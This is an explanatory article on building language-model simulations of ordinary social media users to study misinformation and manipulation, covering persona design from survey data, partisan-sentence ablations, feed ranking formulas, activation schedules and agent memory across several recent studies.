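# Simulating Ordinary Social Media Users with Language Models to Study Misinformation and Manipulation

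## What a simulated social media population is and why researchers build one

A simulated social media population is a set of accounts on an artificial social network, where a large language model writes what each account posts and chooses what it shares. Researchers use them to study misinformation, meaning false or misleading claims, and manipulation, meaning organised efforts to shift what people believe or repeat. Most of the accounts represent ordinary people who scroll, sometimes repost and often do nothing.

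The method combines two older tools, the agent-based model and the large language model. An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many separate actors, called agents, affect one another step by step while the researcher watches for patterns in the whole group. Researchers use such models to find mechanisms rather than to predict precise outcomes (Törnberg, Valeeva et al., 2023, *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*). A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet, to predict the next word from the words before it. The text a program gives the model is the prompt, and the model's continuation is its reply.

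In this field, an agent is a language model with a small program around it. The program assembles a prompt, sends it to the model, interprets the reply as an action and carries out that action on the simulated platform. Verbs such as "reads" and "decides" are shorthand for this exchange. The prompt includes a persona, a private text that describes who the agent is supposed to be and stays much the same from turn to turn. It also includes a constantly changing feed, a handful of posts that a rule selects in imitation of a platform's recommendations. Other agents never see the persona, but they may see a public biography, the short profile text beside an account's name.

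Suppose Marta is a simulated user on the platform described in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026). Her persona is a list of plain statements: you are female, you are 44, you are from Ohio, you consider yourself slightly conservative, you think health care is the country's most important problem, you like fishing. On her turn, the program adds ten posts to the persona, one of which wrongly announces that a local hospital is about to close. The model can repost one of the ten, share a news headline with a comment, or do nothing. It reposts the hospital story, which matches Marta's concern about health care, though no prompt told it to spread a falsehood. A second prompt then shows the biography and follower count of the post's author and asks whether Marta will follow that account. The model answers yes, the program adds a link to the network,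 and the turn passes to another agent. Most of the paper's runs repeat this cycle for 5,000 steps with 500 agents.

### Ordinary users and operators

Marta is an ordinary-user agent, a simulated account with no assigned campaign goal. It acts based on its persona, its feed and any memory of its own activity that the program supplies. An operator agent, by contrast, is instructed to shift what other accounts believe or share. The two kinds of agent differ in their prompts, but they may run on the same model and post through the same platform.

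In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put 40 ordinary-user agents, which they call organic, on a network with 10 operators. The prompt for each organic agent describes it as a social media user discussing a given topic, gives it a personal profile, and lets it post, reply, re-share or stay silent at each step. The operators' prompt adds a political candidate to promote and a hashtag to spread. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 ordinary users, whom they call civilians, alongside 1,000 operators. They compute every outcome over the civilians alone, because the study is meant to detect shifts in that audience.

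A "neutral" ordinary-user agent has no campaign goal, but it can still have opinions and biases. In the Orlando study, half of the organic agents were designed to hold views in line with the campaign and half to hold opposing views. The prompt also makes every one of them a participant in political discussion, whereas most of the personas that Törnberg and colleagues drew from survey data represent people who never discuss politics on social media.

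Other leanings are unplanned and come from the language model. In *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2024) simulated a mayoral election in an invented town. Voters in the control condition had randomly generated personality traits and the simple goal of having a good day and voting. They still began with a clear preference for the candidate who campaigned on environmental regulation and social programmes over the one who promised tax breaks and jobs. The team suggests that this may reflect the left-leaning tendency that earlier studies found in language models. The lead disappeared as the agents interacted, and the demonstration is too small to establish the cause of the initial preference, but it shows that a simulated audience can start out favouring one side without any manipulation.

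Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, had language models answer misinformation surveys in place of real participants and found that the models overstated how closely sharing follows belief. If agents on a simulated platform have the same bias, their decisions to share false stories will depend more on belief than people's do.

### Why researchers simulate

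The practical reason is that platforms have cut off many of the ways researchers used to collect data. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter, now X, ended free academic access to its programming interface in 2023, and that Meta shut CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later. Gardener (2026) reports in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* that a British expert taskforce, in a report with Boutopoulou as lead author, concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to the data they need on misinformation and other harms.

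Researchers' access to platform data may be improving in Europe. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request non-public data from the largest online platforms. X was slow to comply, and Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, attribute €40 million of X's €120 million fine in December 2025 to its failures on researcher access. In July 2026, the European Commission announced that X had committed to remedies (*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

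Better access to platform data would weaken the case for simulation but not remove it. Records of what happened on a platform are a poor guide to what caused it, and they don't cover feeds that no company has built. Törnberg and colleagues add that even a large randomised trial, which changes the feed for some users and compares them with others, measures effects on individuals and misses how the change alters the way users interact. Olejnik and colleagues note that a campaign's traces are scattered across platforms and that the important signals may become clear only after it has unfolded. In a simulation, the researcher knows from the start which accounts are operators and can log which of their posts reached whom.

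Researchers still need platform data to check simulated users against real ones. The restrictions on data access that make simulation attractive also make that check harder.

Researchers also build simulated populations for an ethical reason, since measuring manipulation directly would require manipulating real people, preferably many of them and without warning. Researchers at the University of Zurich did something close to this when they posted AI-written messages in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported criticism that the forum's members had never consented. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted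 Secret AI Experiment* reported that Reddit's top lawyer called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment" and that the university said the results would not be published.

Puelma Touzel and colleagues call experiments of this kind at the scale of a society "ethically and logistically impractical". They add that people with bad intentions can try any tactic on the public, while those who want to build defences generally cannot. A simulation narrows that gap cheaply. Their system simulated 24 hours of activity by 20 agents in under two and a half hours, for about ten dollars.

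### From rumour equations to language models

The earliest forerunners of these populations tracked groups rather than individuals. Daley and Kendall (1964), in *Epidemics and Rumours*, applied the mathematics of infectious disease to rumours. *Rumour Spreading In Community Based Networks* (2026) summarises their model as dividing a population into ignorants, who have not heard the rumour; spreaders, who are passing it on; and stiflers, who have heard it and stopped spreading it. Unlike an infected person, who recovers with time, a spreader stops after meeting someone who already knows the rumour.

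That one change alters the result. Let X, Y and Z be the numbers of ignorants, spreaders and stiflers, N their total and β the rate of contact, and suppose that a spreader stops at the first meeting with an informed person. The number of spreaders then changes at the rate

βXY/N − βY(Y + Z)/N

where the first term counts new spreaders and the second counts those who stop. Since Y + Z equals N − X, the expression reduces to βY(2X − N)/N. The rumour therefore gains spreaders as long as more than half of the population has not heard it, however low the contact rate. For a disease the second term would be γY, with γ the recovery rate, and a fast enough recovery would end the outbreak before it began. Daley and Kendall had warned that even the qualitative results need not match what the analogy with epidemics suggests.

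Later models placed each person in a network and gave them a rule for how messages spread. In the linear threshold model, someone adopts a message once enough of their contacts have done so. In the independent cascade model, each new adopter gets a single chance to pass it to each contact. Agent-based models of social media also use simple rules, often with one number between −1 and 1 for an agent's opinion and another for its homophily, the tendency to connect with others like itself. Such rules are transparent and quick to run, but the agents don't read or write text, so they cannot misread a headline, mock it or share it with a sceptical comment.

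Language models gave simulated people the speech that earlier simulations lacked. *Social Simulacra* (2022) introduced a design tool that fills a planned online community with thousands of invented members and their posts. Participants in its evaluation often could not tell the output from real community behaviour. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) placed 25 agents in a small simulated town and gave each one a paragraph of biography and a system for storing memories, reflecting on them and planning. The researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days the invitation spread, and agents turned up together at the right time. In a conventional game, a designer would have had to script tens of characters by hand to get the same scene. However, the researchers tested whether the behaviour looked believable, and the test used no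 data on real people.

Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023) built the *S3* simulator from real social media records, with one network of 8,563 users around gender discrimination and another of 17,945 around nuclear energy. Each agent could forward a post, write one or stay inactive. They compared the simulated spread of news with the real curve and with the two rule-based network models, threshold and cascade. On gender discrimination, S3 had the smallest error, at 0.051 against 0.065 for the threshold model and 0.074 for the cascade model. On nuclear energy it had the largest, at 0.103 against 0.081 and 0.075. On this evidence, a researcher who only wants to know how many people will hear a story has little reason to use a language model. Language models are useful for simulating what the older models leave out, such as the wording of posts, the emotion in them and how an agent's response depends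 on both.

Also in 2023, Törnberg and colleagues used the method to study platform design, with 500 personas based on respondents to a large American election survey. By 2024 the simulations were more elaborate. Puelma Touzel and colleagues connected their agents to a working server of Mastodon, an open-source social network. OASIS, a simulator of Twitter and Reddit, could scale to millions of agents.

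Hand-written rules were too simple, but modellers could see how they simplified behaviour, which is harder with prompts. A modeller who sets homophily to 0.8 knows exactly how much it counts in every decision. If a persona instead includes the sentence "You strongly prefer to connect with like-minded others", the weight of that sentence relative to the others depends on the language model. The wording of personas can have a large effect. When Michailidis and colleagues deleted a few openly partisan statements from the personas, a network that had split almost completely by party formed cross-party ties at rates closer to those on real Twitter.

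### What the populations are for

Researchers use these populations to study three kinds of question. The first is how false stories spread, including which agents pass them on, how fast, and where they stop. This is the old problem of how rumours spread, and simulating it requires no operators because ordinary-user agents do all the spreading. Gao and colleagues worked with real news events, but researchers can count who has heard a fabricated story at each step in the same way.

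The second use is to study what manipulators change. The ordinary users are the audience, and the researcher has to separate the campaign's effect from what the agents would have done anyway. Olejnik and colleagues do this by running the same civilians again without operators. Their measure captures movement on the simulator's own scale and, they write, "does not estimate real-world persuasion". A manipulator's effect also depends on the size of the population. In the mayoral election, a single malicious agent seemed to wipe out the favourite's lead among 20 agents but made little difference among 100.

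The third is what happens when a platform changes its rules, whether by moderating posts or by ordering the feed differently. Törnberg and colleagues gave the same 500 personas three feeds: popular posts from followed accounts, popular posts from everyone, and a "bridging" feed that favours posts with likes from the opposing party. The first feed kept the parties apart, the second brought them together but with more toxic language, and the bridging feed produced more contact across party lines with less toxicity. The researchers call this evidence tentative. They aimed to map possible outcomes that could guide later research, rather than to forecast what real users would do.

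## Writing the personas

Agents in a simulated population usually run on the same language model, so they differ in large part because of their personas. Five hundred personas are too many to write by hand, so researchers take the details from census tables, surveys, interviews or people's old posts, or ask a language model to make them up.

Many authors explain little about that choice. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Personae?*, reviewed 63 studies from leading AI conferences that gave personas to language models. In 41 of them the authors did not discuss whether the personas were representative of any group, and 27 aimed at an undefined "general population".

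### Where the facts come from

The easiest way to write personas is from demographics alone. A program draws an age, sex, race and state from census figures and turns them into a description. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, drew 1,000 personas for each American state. They used census tables showing how often attributes occur together, because drawing each attribute separately can produce someone who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford health insurance. The resulting population matches census proportions, and the method requires no private data.

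However, demographics provide very little information about any one person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured this with 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a study they have since updated with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The participants answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The model then predicted each person's answers from different kinds of information, which never included the answers it had to predict.

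| Basis for the prediction | Share of answers that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample, with no model | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| A two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Survey answers and interview together | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Personas built from demographics did about one point better than giving everybody the most common answer. Personas built from a self-written paragraph, the closest thing in the study to a social media profile, did no better. Only long records of a person's views and experiences clearly improved the results.

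Interviews let people bring up what matters to them, but they are expensive. Even with an AI voice interviewer, Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Accuracy was still 67.1% after they randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, so a shorter interview might do almost as well, though a random fifth of a long interview is not the same as a short one. They have not released the interviews, so a team that wants such personas has to collect its own. Several of the researchers also have stakes in companies that simulate people, which began after the data collection.

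Survey records are easier to get, and every respondent has answered the same questions. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built personas from existing records in the German Socio-Economic Panel, which questions the same households year after year. Their predictions improved as the personas held more information, with diminishing returns. When the personas used all the available information, the raw record of a person's past answers predicted better than a narrative summary in every model they tried. Some simulators use survey data more loosely. For example, the simulator by Puelma Touzel and colleagues can give agents scores for social values from published figures for demographic groups, rather than basing each agent on an individual respondent.

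A person's old posts seem like ideal material for a persona, since the agent has to imitate how that person posts. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this with the posts of 1,186 real X users who had written about the 2024 American presidential election. Six language models replied to the same tweets that these users had answered. Some prompts included only a number for the user's political leaning, while others included the username, the biography and 30 past tweets.

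The tweets made the models much better at matching partisan users' leanings but worse at simulating neutral users. When DeepSeek's model simulated Republican users, about 45% of its replies leaned Republican with the number alone and 95% with the tweets. For neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%, and the model made most of these users sound partisan. The models also exaggerated users' style. Real users left out emojis in 87% of their tweets and hashtags in 96%, but more than 49% of replies from Mistral's models contained them. Nudo and colleagues call this pattern "generative exaggeration" and found it stronger for right-leaning users than for left-leaning ones. Their data covered only election talk, so if a person posted mostly about cooking, the model would have seen only their posts about Trump and Harris. They acknowledge that users' general histories might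 have given different results.

The remaining source is the language model itself. Li and colleagues compared four kinds of persona, each with more machine-written content than the last. The first kind consisted of the census descriptions. For the second, a model filled in measurable details such as income and occupation from fixed lists. For the third, it added subjective details such as party and leisure tastes, and for the fourth, it wrote free-form life stories. The team used six models to produce about a million personas and had models vote and answer opinion questions in character.

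The bare census descriptions came closest to real election results. As the models wrote more, the simulated electorate moved left, and in one simulation of the 2024 election the Democrats won every state when the personas had life stories. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though those results were probably in the models' training data. The personas' tastes shifted too, towards greener cars, liberal arts degrees, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. One model leaned right instead. The life stories were also unusually cheerful, often using words such as "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioning hardship. If false stories appeal most to people who are angry or struggling, simulations using these personas will understate how far they spread.

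Extra detail improved Park and colleagues' predictions because it came from the people being simulated. It made Li and colleagues' results worse because the model supplied it, which pulled the simulated population toward the kind of person the model tends to describe. Posting histories only partly fit this explanation, since the users wrote them and the models still exaggerated them.

Almost all of this evidence concerns survey answers and votes. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, warn that a good match in one setting cannot rule out systematic errors in a related one. A persona that predicts someone's views on taxes may still poorly predict whether they will repost a rumour.

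### From a survey record to a persona

Researchers who simulate American social media often start from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey of voters that runs every four years. Törnberg and colleagues wrote a program that turns a respondent's answers into short sentences, most of them beginning with "You". Michailidis and colleagues use a similar method with the 2020 survey.

The respondent's sex, age, income, religion, education and state each become a sentence in the persona, and skipped questions are left out. ANES respondents also rate parties, politicians and groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). A rating of 90 or more becomes "You love X", and a rating of 10 or less becomes "You hate X". The program drops ratings in between, on the assumption that the person does not care much about those subjects.

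Party loyalty comes from the thermometer as well. Törnberg and colleagues subtract one party's rating from the other's to get a score between −1 and 1:

P = (rating of Republicans − rating of Democrats) / 100

The personas base party attachment on a score because many voters who call themselves independent are firmly attached to one party. A score far from zero becomes a sentence such as "You are a strong Democrat", and a score near zero becomes "You prefer neither party".

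Suppose Marta, the 44-year-old from Ohio, rated Republicans 92, Democrats 8 and journalists 45 in the survey. Her score is 0.84, which counts as strong in this example.

| Marta's answer | Sentence in her persona |
|---|---|
| Female, 44, Ohio | You are female. Age: 44. You are from Ohio. |
| Slightly conservative | You consider yourself slightly conservative. |
| Most important problem: health care | You think the most important problem is health care. |
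| Republicans 92 | You love Republicans. |
| Democrats 8 | You hate Democrats. |
| Score of 0.84, from the same two ratings | You are a strong Republican. |
| Journalists 45 | none |
| Voted for Trump | You voted for Donald Trump in 2020. |

Marta's persona contains four partisan sentences, three based on two numbers from a questionnaire and one on her vote. But someone who met her would hear about her politics at most once.

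If a respondent never discusses politics on social media, Törnberg and colleagues leave out the political attributes and describe hobbies instead. They then ask a language model to add plausible traits, such as a favourite sports team or "specific political opinions". In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) had a model infer an occupation and detailed hobbies for each respondent. A persona based on real survey data can therefore still contain a fair amount of the invented text that caused problems for Li and colleagues.

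Michailidis and colleagues also use the persona to generate the public biography. They give the model the full persona and ask for a profile of at most 140 characters. Marta's might read "Ohio. Fishing, family, affordable health care." Other agents see only this profile, so they may never learn that she loves Republicans if the model leaves it out.

### Taking the partisan sentences out

Michailidis and colleagues tested how much of the division in a simulated network comes from sentences like Marta's. They ran an ablation, an experiment that removes components and leaves the rest unchanged. They first removed the love and hate statements, then also the sentence about party, and finally the sentence about the 2020 vote. They kept demographics, ideology, important problems and hobbies throughout. Without the four partisan sentences, Marta still considers herself slightly conservative and worries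 about health care.

They began with agents that had never interacted. Each persona answered a questionnaire one question at a time, with no record of its earlier answers. The first measure was the feeling gap, the rating an agent gives its own party minus the rating it gives the other. With full personas, the average gap was 15 points wider than among the survey respondents they were based on, even though the personas included those respondents' own feelings. One likely reason is that the recipe turns ratings of 90 and 100 into the same word, "love".

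Deleting the love and hate statements reduced the gap to the survey's value but did not change how the agents judged each other's character. Under full personas, every Democratic agent called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent said the same of Democrats. These judgements, and the agents' stated unwillingness to follow someone from the other party, softened only once the party sentence was deleted.

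The team then ran its usual simulation, 500 agents for 5,000 steps, with ten replicates of each setting, meaning complete runs with different random seeds. The headline results come from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and a feed that draws half its posts from accounts the agent follows and half from a rule that favours the opposing party. To measure division the team used the E-I index:

E-I = (cross-party links − same-party links) / (all links between partisans)

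A value of −1 means that nobody follows anyone from the other party. With full personas, the network was close to −1, even though the feed kept showing every agent posts from the other party. Removing the partisan sentences from the personas moved the network from almost complete segregation toward almost full mixing. The largest shift, which was statistically significant, came from removing the love and hate statements together with the party sentence. Strongly partisan agents also lost some of their advantage in reposts.

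Removing sentences only from the public biographies had little effect, and the index stayed clearly negative whichever sentences the team removed. Larooij and Törnberg, whose platform code the experiment reuses, had also found the division largely unchanged when they hid biographies altogether. In these simulations, agents sort themselves by party mainly because of their own prompts, and much less because of what they can see about each other.

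The team then compared the simulated networks with real ones. Gopal and colleagues had found that 21.5% of the Twitter connections among about 4,000 American legislators crossed party lines, which corresponds to an E-I index of −0.57. Agents with full personas formed almost no cross-party ties. Republican agents came close to the legislators' figure once the team removed the love and hate statements and the party sentence. Democratic agents did so only after the team also removed the vote sentence, and by then the feeling gap was smaller than in the survey.

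Another benchmark came from Halberstam and Knight, who studied Twitter users during the 2012 election and found that 33% of liberals followed conservatives, while 20% of conservatives followed liberals. In the questionnaire, with all the partisan sentences removed, 46.0% of Democratic agents and 22.4% of Republican agents said they would follow someone from the other party. The Republican figure is close to the benchmark, but the Democratic one is 13 points too high. It is also hard to judge whether the agents should show a difference between the parties at all, because a later field experiment on Twitter found that users on both sides preferred their own party equally strongly.

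No version of the persona matched every benchmark. Deleting the love and hate statements made the feeling gap realistic but left the simulated network split in two, so a researcher who checked only the feeling gap would have wrongly concluded that the agents were realistic.

### Why a few sentences weigh so much

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience, or how much a subject matters to a person at a given moment. A survey respondent has to take a position on every question, including those she has never thought about, and her answers record where she stands but not how much she cares. The recipe turns each position into a sentence and includes all the sentences in the model's prompt on every turn. Marta may think about the Democratic Party twice a year, but her agent has "You hate Democrats" in its prompt even when it reads about a hospital, a fishing contest or the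 weather. Language models tend to produce text that fits what they have just read, so each survey answer acts as an instruction for everything the agent writes.

Telling a persona not to discuss politics may not help either. The team points to research on "ironic rebound", in which a sentence such as "You never talk about politics" brings up the subject it is meant to exclude.

If political sentences dominate because the rest of the persona is thin, adding other strong preferences should dilute them. The team tested this by adding "You love soccer" to half of the personas and "You hate soccer" to the rest. The soccer sentences did not change political division under any version of the persona. As the political sentences disappeared, agents began to sort by soccer instead, which fits the idea that the remaining sentences gain weight. But the soccer divide soon levelled off and stayed far smaller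 than the political one.

Salience therefore explains at most part of the result. Equal sentences about party and sport had unequal effects, and the model evidently gave party more weight than sport when choosing whom to follow. It may have learned this from people, who do the same. The team measured the effects of adding and removing sentences but did not observe how the model weighed them, so the explanation remains a reasonable guess.

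Some researchers expect interviews to help, since people in an open conversation tend to talk about what matters to them. Park and colleagues found only modest support for this. They compared simulations with real respondents on eight known distortions, including how strongly attitudes correlate with ideology. That correlation averaged 0.57 in simulations built from demographics, 0.38 in simulations built from interviews and surveys together, and 0.26 among real respondents. Across all eight distortions, interviews alone closed a median of 42% of the gap between demographic simulations and real respondents. Survey answers alone closed 40%, so interviews had almost no advantage over surveys.

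Another possible remedy is to change how the prompt tells the model to use the facts about a person. The prompt in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) supplies a person's answers and tells the model to use them "as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy". Michailidis and colleagues changed only the content of the personas, so their experiment does not show whether a similar instruction would make a model follow "You hate Democrats" less rigidly.

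### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment shows convincingly that changing the wording of personas can create or remove a divided network on the same platform. The team found the same pattern with four language models from three companies and with a second, chronological feed, although they ran the newest model, gpt-5.4-mini, with only 200 personas and 2,000 steps.

Removing the sentence about party does not show which persona is right. An agent without that sentence has much less reason to sort by party, so some rise in cross-party ties was to be expected. A share that climbs from almost zero toward full mixing also has to pass 21.5%, so reaching that figure is weak evidence that the agents now behave like people. The team itself says that ablations should measure how sensitive a conclusion is, not search for the correct persona.

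Another weakness is that neither benchmark describes ordinary users. Legislators follow each other partly for work. Halberstam and Knight could classify only people who followed politicians, and these people are more likely to be strong partisans. Ordinary users are probably less divided than they are, which would put the full personas even further from reality. The data also come from unusual periods, the 2012 election campaign and the first year of the pandemic. The team uses both networks as outside comparisons and does not claim that they validate anything.

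The experiment also included no false stories or operators, but it has indirect and serious importance for research on manipulation. If half of a simulated audience already loves a candidate and the other half hates him, the first half will eagerly share his campaign's messages and the second will resist them, because of the recipe used to write the personas.

### Choosing and documenting a persona

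Michailidis and colleagues end with an eight-point checklist for reporting personas, and Batzner and colleagues offer another for any study that uses personas. Together, the two checklists suggest an order of work.

Before collecting any facts, a researcher should be able to say whom the agents represent and what behaviour is under study. Törnberg and colleagues wanted to simulate Twitter users, so they sampled only ANES respondents who said they used Twitter, a group younger and more Democratic than the country. A study of health rumours in a retirement community would need different people and probably different questions, since a persona's trust in doctors would be more useful to know than its 2020 vote.

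The best affordable source is usually a record of real answers from the population being studied. Posting histories suit studies of style or of particular communities, if the researcher checks for exaggeration and makes sure that neutral users stay neutral. Model-written text is safest for details that should not affect the outcome, such as names. Even hobbies may affect it, given what Li and colleagues found about films and cars.

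The researcher then has to decide what each sentence in the persona is for. Michailidis and colleagues ask authors to state which attributes should act as instructions and which should stay in the background. An attribute can also stay out of the prompt. If Marta's party is needed only to measure whether the network divides, the program can keep it in a table for the analysis.

The researcher should then test how robust the result is by rerunning the simulation without the sentences most likely to drive it, first one at a time and then together, with enough replicates for a statistical test. The researcher should also reword the persona while keeping its facts, since changing prose to a bulleted list can be enough to alter behaviour, and repeat the work on models from several companies to see whether the direction and size of the effect hold. A study of a manipulation campaign could run both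 the campaign and its comparison without the love and hate statements. If the campaign works only on agents that have those statements, the result depends on how the personas were written as much as on the campaign.

What a study varies also limits what its author can conclude. Michailidis and colleagues held the platform fixed and changed the personas, so their findings are about personas. To show that a feed divides people, a researcher has to change the feed and keep the personas the same.

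Much of this is useless to readers who cannot see the personas. Batzner and colleagues found that 50 of their 63 studies linked to some supplementary material, but some of the repositories held only a few sample personas or incomplete scripts for generating them. A usable record would contain:

- the source of the facts, the sampling rule, and how the sample differs from the population it represents;
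- the complete prompt, word for word, with the rule that produced each sentence, including cut-offs such as 90 and 10;
- the full set of personas, with any text that a model wrote marked as such, and the name of that model;
- the public biographies, separately, with the prompt that generated them;
- the results for every version of the persona, and every real-world benchmark the simulation missed as well as those it matched.

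Publishing the full text of personas built from posting histories would expose the people who wrote the posts. A team can still release its selection rules, its prompt template and a few invented examples, and give other researchers controlled access to the rest.

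## What an agent sees, remembers and does at each turn

An agent's persona stays the same, but the rest of its prompt changes at every turn, and the program limits what the agent can do in response. The prompt's contents and the allowed actions determine which agents see a rumour and which can pass it on. Researchers make these choices in very different ways and sometimes describe them in a single line of an appendix.

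### The turn loop

Most simulators run some version of this loop:

```
create the agents, the starting posts and the follow links
for each step:
    for each agent:
        with probability p, mark the agent as active
    for each active agent:
        feed   = the K posts that the feed rule picks
        memory = the agent's own activity over the last W steps
        reply  = model(persona, memory, feed, allowed actions)
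        if the reply is not an allowed action:
            ask again, up to N times, then skip the turn
        store the action
    carry out the stored actions: add posts, raise counts, add links
```

Here p is the activation probability, the chance that an agent takes a turn at a given step. K is the feed length, and W is the memory window, the span of an agent's own recent activity included in its prompt.

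The program carries out the actions in its last line, at the end of the step, so agents in the same step cannot see each other's posts. In the simulator that Michailidis and colleagues used, agents act one at a time, so Marta's repost could appear in the next agent's feed. The delay is harmless if a step represents three minutes, but if it represents a day, nobody can answer a rumour until the next day.

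Three recent studies differ widely in design. Orlando and colleagues placed operators among ordinary users, as described earlier. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, tested ways of getting users to engage with verified news. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran agents on several language models in one network to see whose posts attracted comments. The agents' personas came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

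| | Orlando and colleagues | Li, Wertz and colleagues | Roytburg and Ippolito |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 50 agents, 40 of them ordinary users; 50 steps | 15,000 agents; 20 steps | 20, 30 or 40 agents; 100 steps |
| Persona | "You are a social media user", a topic, and a profile based on a real Twitter user | Name, username, age, gender, education | Name, biography and up to five past posts of a Moltbook account |
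| Who acts | Every agent, with a random draw (threshold 0.5) governing the action | Every agent at every step | A random 30% at each step |
| Feed | Up to 100 posts, half from followed accounts | 40 posts, at random from a fixed pool | 20 posts, ranked by comments and recency, with random noise |
| Memory | Past interactions and the response to its own posts | Feeds and actions of the last five steps | A recap of its recent activity, then a one-line persona reminder |
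| Actions | Post, reply, re-share, like, follow, stay silent | Like, comment, repost, follow | Post, comment, or open a thread first |
| Model | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o-mini | Five open models, one per agent |

### Who takes a turn

The simplest rule activates every agent at every step. Giving every agent the same fixed chance of acting at each step is more realistic. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026), a simulated day has 480 three-minute steps, and each agent has a 1% chance of acting at each one. Each agent therefore gets about five turns a day on average, with no difference between users who are active at night and those who are active in the morning.

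OASIS, the widely used simulator of X and Reddit, gives each agent its own timetable. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, store 24 numbers per agent, one for each hour of the day. Where they have a user's real posting record, they compute the number for user i in hour j as

P(i, j) = f(i, j) / max f(k, j)

where f(i, j) is how often that user posted in that hour and the denominator is the figure for the busiest user k in the group. Suppose Marta's real counterpart posts twice between eight and nine in the evening, and the busiest user posts 20 times. Marta's probability is 0.1. An hour contains 20 steps, so if the program draws at every step she gets about two turns, which matches her record. But the match is luck. If the busiest user had posted only four times, Marta's probability would be 0.5 and she would get ten turns. The formula preserves who is busier than whom, and when,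 but not how much anyone posts. Even so, it beat having every agent active all the time, which made the simulated spread of real stories fit the record worse.

The 0.5 threshold in Orlando and colleagues' study is harder to interpret. Their main text describes agents that choose their own actions, but the appendix says that a random number generator with a threshold of 0.5 governed which actions were selected, while the language model wrote the content. A quiet agent may therefore have been quiet because of its persona or because of the random draw.

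### What the feed shows

A feed rule has to pick a few dozen posts out of thousands. Orlando and colleagues take half from accounts the agent follows and half at random from everyone else. OASIS makes a similar split for its version of X but ranks the posts as well. Posts from followed accounts rank by likes. Each post from a stranger gets a score:

score = R × F × S

S measures how similar the post is to the user's profile and recent posts. F = max(1, log₁₀₀₀(followers + 1)) raises the score of posts by authors with more than about a thousand followers, doubling it at a million. R = ln((271.8 − age) / 100) falls from 1 for a brand-new post to 0 at an age of 171.8 on the simulator's clock. A false story from an account with few followers therefore reaches strangers only while it is new, and mainly those who already write about similar things.

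For Reddit, OASIS uses that site's published "hot" formula:

h = log₁₀(max(|v|, 1)) + sign(v) × t / 45,000

where v is upvotes minus downvotes and t is the posting time in seconds from a fixed date. For posts with more upvotes than downvotes, ten times the votes is worth 45,000 seconds, so an older post needs ten times the votes to match one posted twelve and a half hours later. Roytburg and Ippolito adapt the formula and replace 45,000 with 800, which shrinks that advantage to about 13 minutes and suits their short runs. They then add random noise to every score, separately for each agent, so that the whole network does not pile onto the same few posts. Their feed hides the number of comments on a post for the same reason and leaves out posts the agent has already commented on.

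Li, Wertz and colleagues do not rank posts by popularity. Their program draws 40 posts from a pool of 467,312 real tweets, keeps about a tenth of the 40 political, and sorts them from newest to oldest. Agents cannot write posts, and nothing they do affects what others see, so each of the 15,000 agents reads alone. This design suits a study of how readers respond to a changed feed, but stories cannot spread from one agent to another.

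In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), agents see only recent posts from their neighbours in a fixed network and get no recommendations. *MIDSim* (2026) delivers posts through separate social and algorithmic channels.

The order of posts in a feed may matter more than the number of posts. Li, Wertz and colleagues found that agents with an unmodified feed of 40 posts gave 70% of their engagement to the first three, leaving 30% for the other 37. People also favour the top of a feed, but they do so because they scroll down and stop. A language model receives the whole feed at once, as text, and models are known to weigh parts of a long text unequally.

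### What the agent remembers

A language model stores nothing between calls, so an agent's memory consists only of what the program puts back into the prompt. Without any memory, Marta's agent could repost the hospital story every time it appeared.

A sliding window is the most direct solution. Li, Wertz and colleagues give the model the agent's feeds and actions from the last five steps and discard everything older. By the sixth step, the model's input includes 200 old posts along with 40 new ones.

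Roytburg and Ippolito give each agent a recap of only its own interactions, which lists a few of its latest posts and comments, the replies to them, and the accounts it deals with most. The recap ends with an instruction to take a different angle from the agent's recent activity. This prevents repetition, but it would be a poor choice for a study of misinformation, where some of the most important users share the same claim every day.

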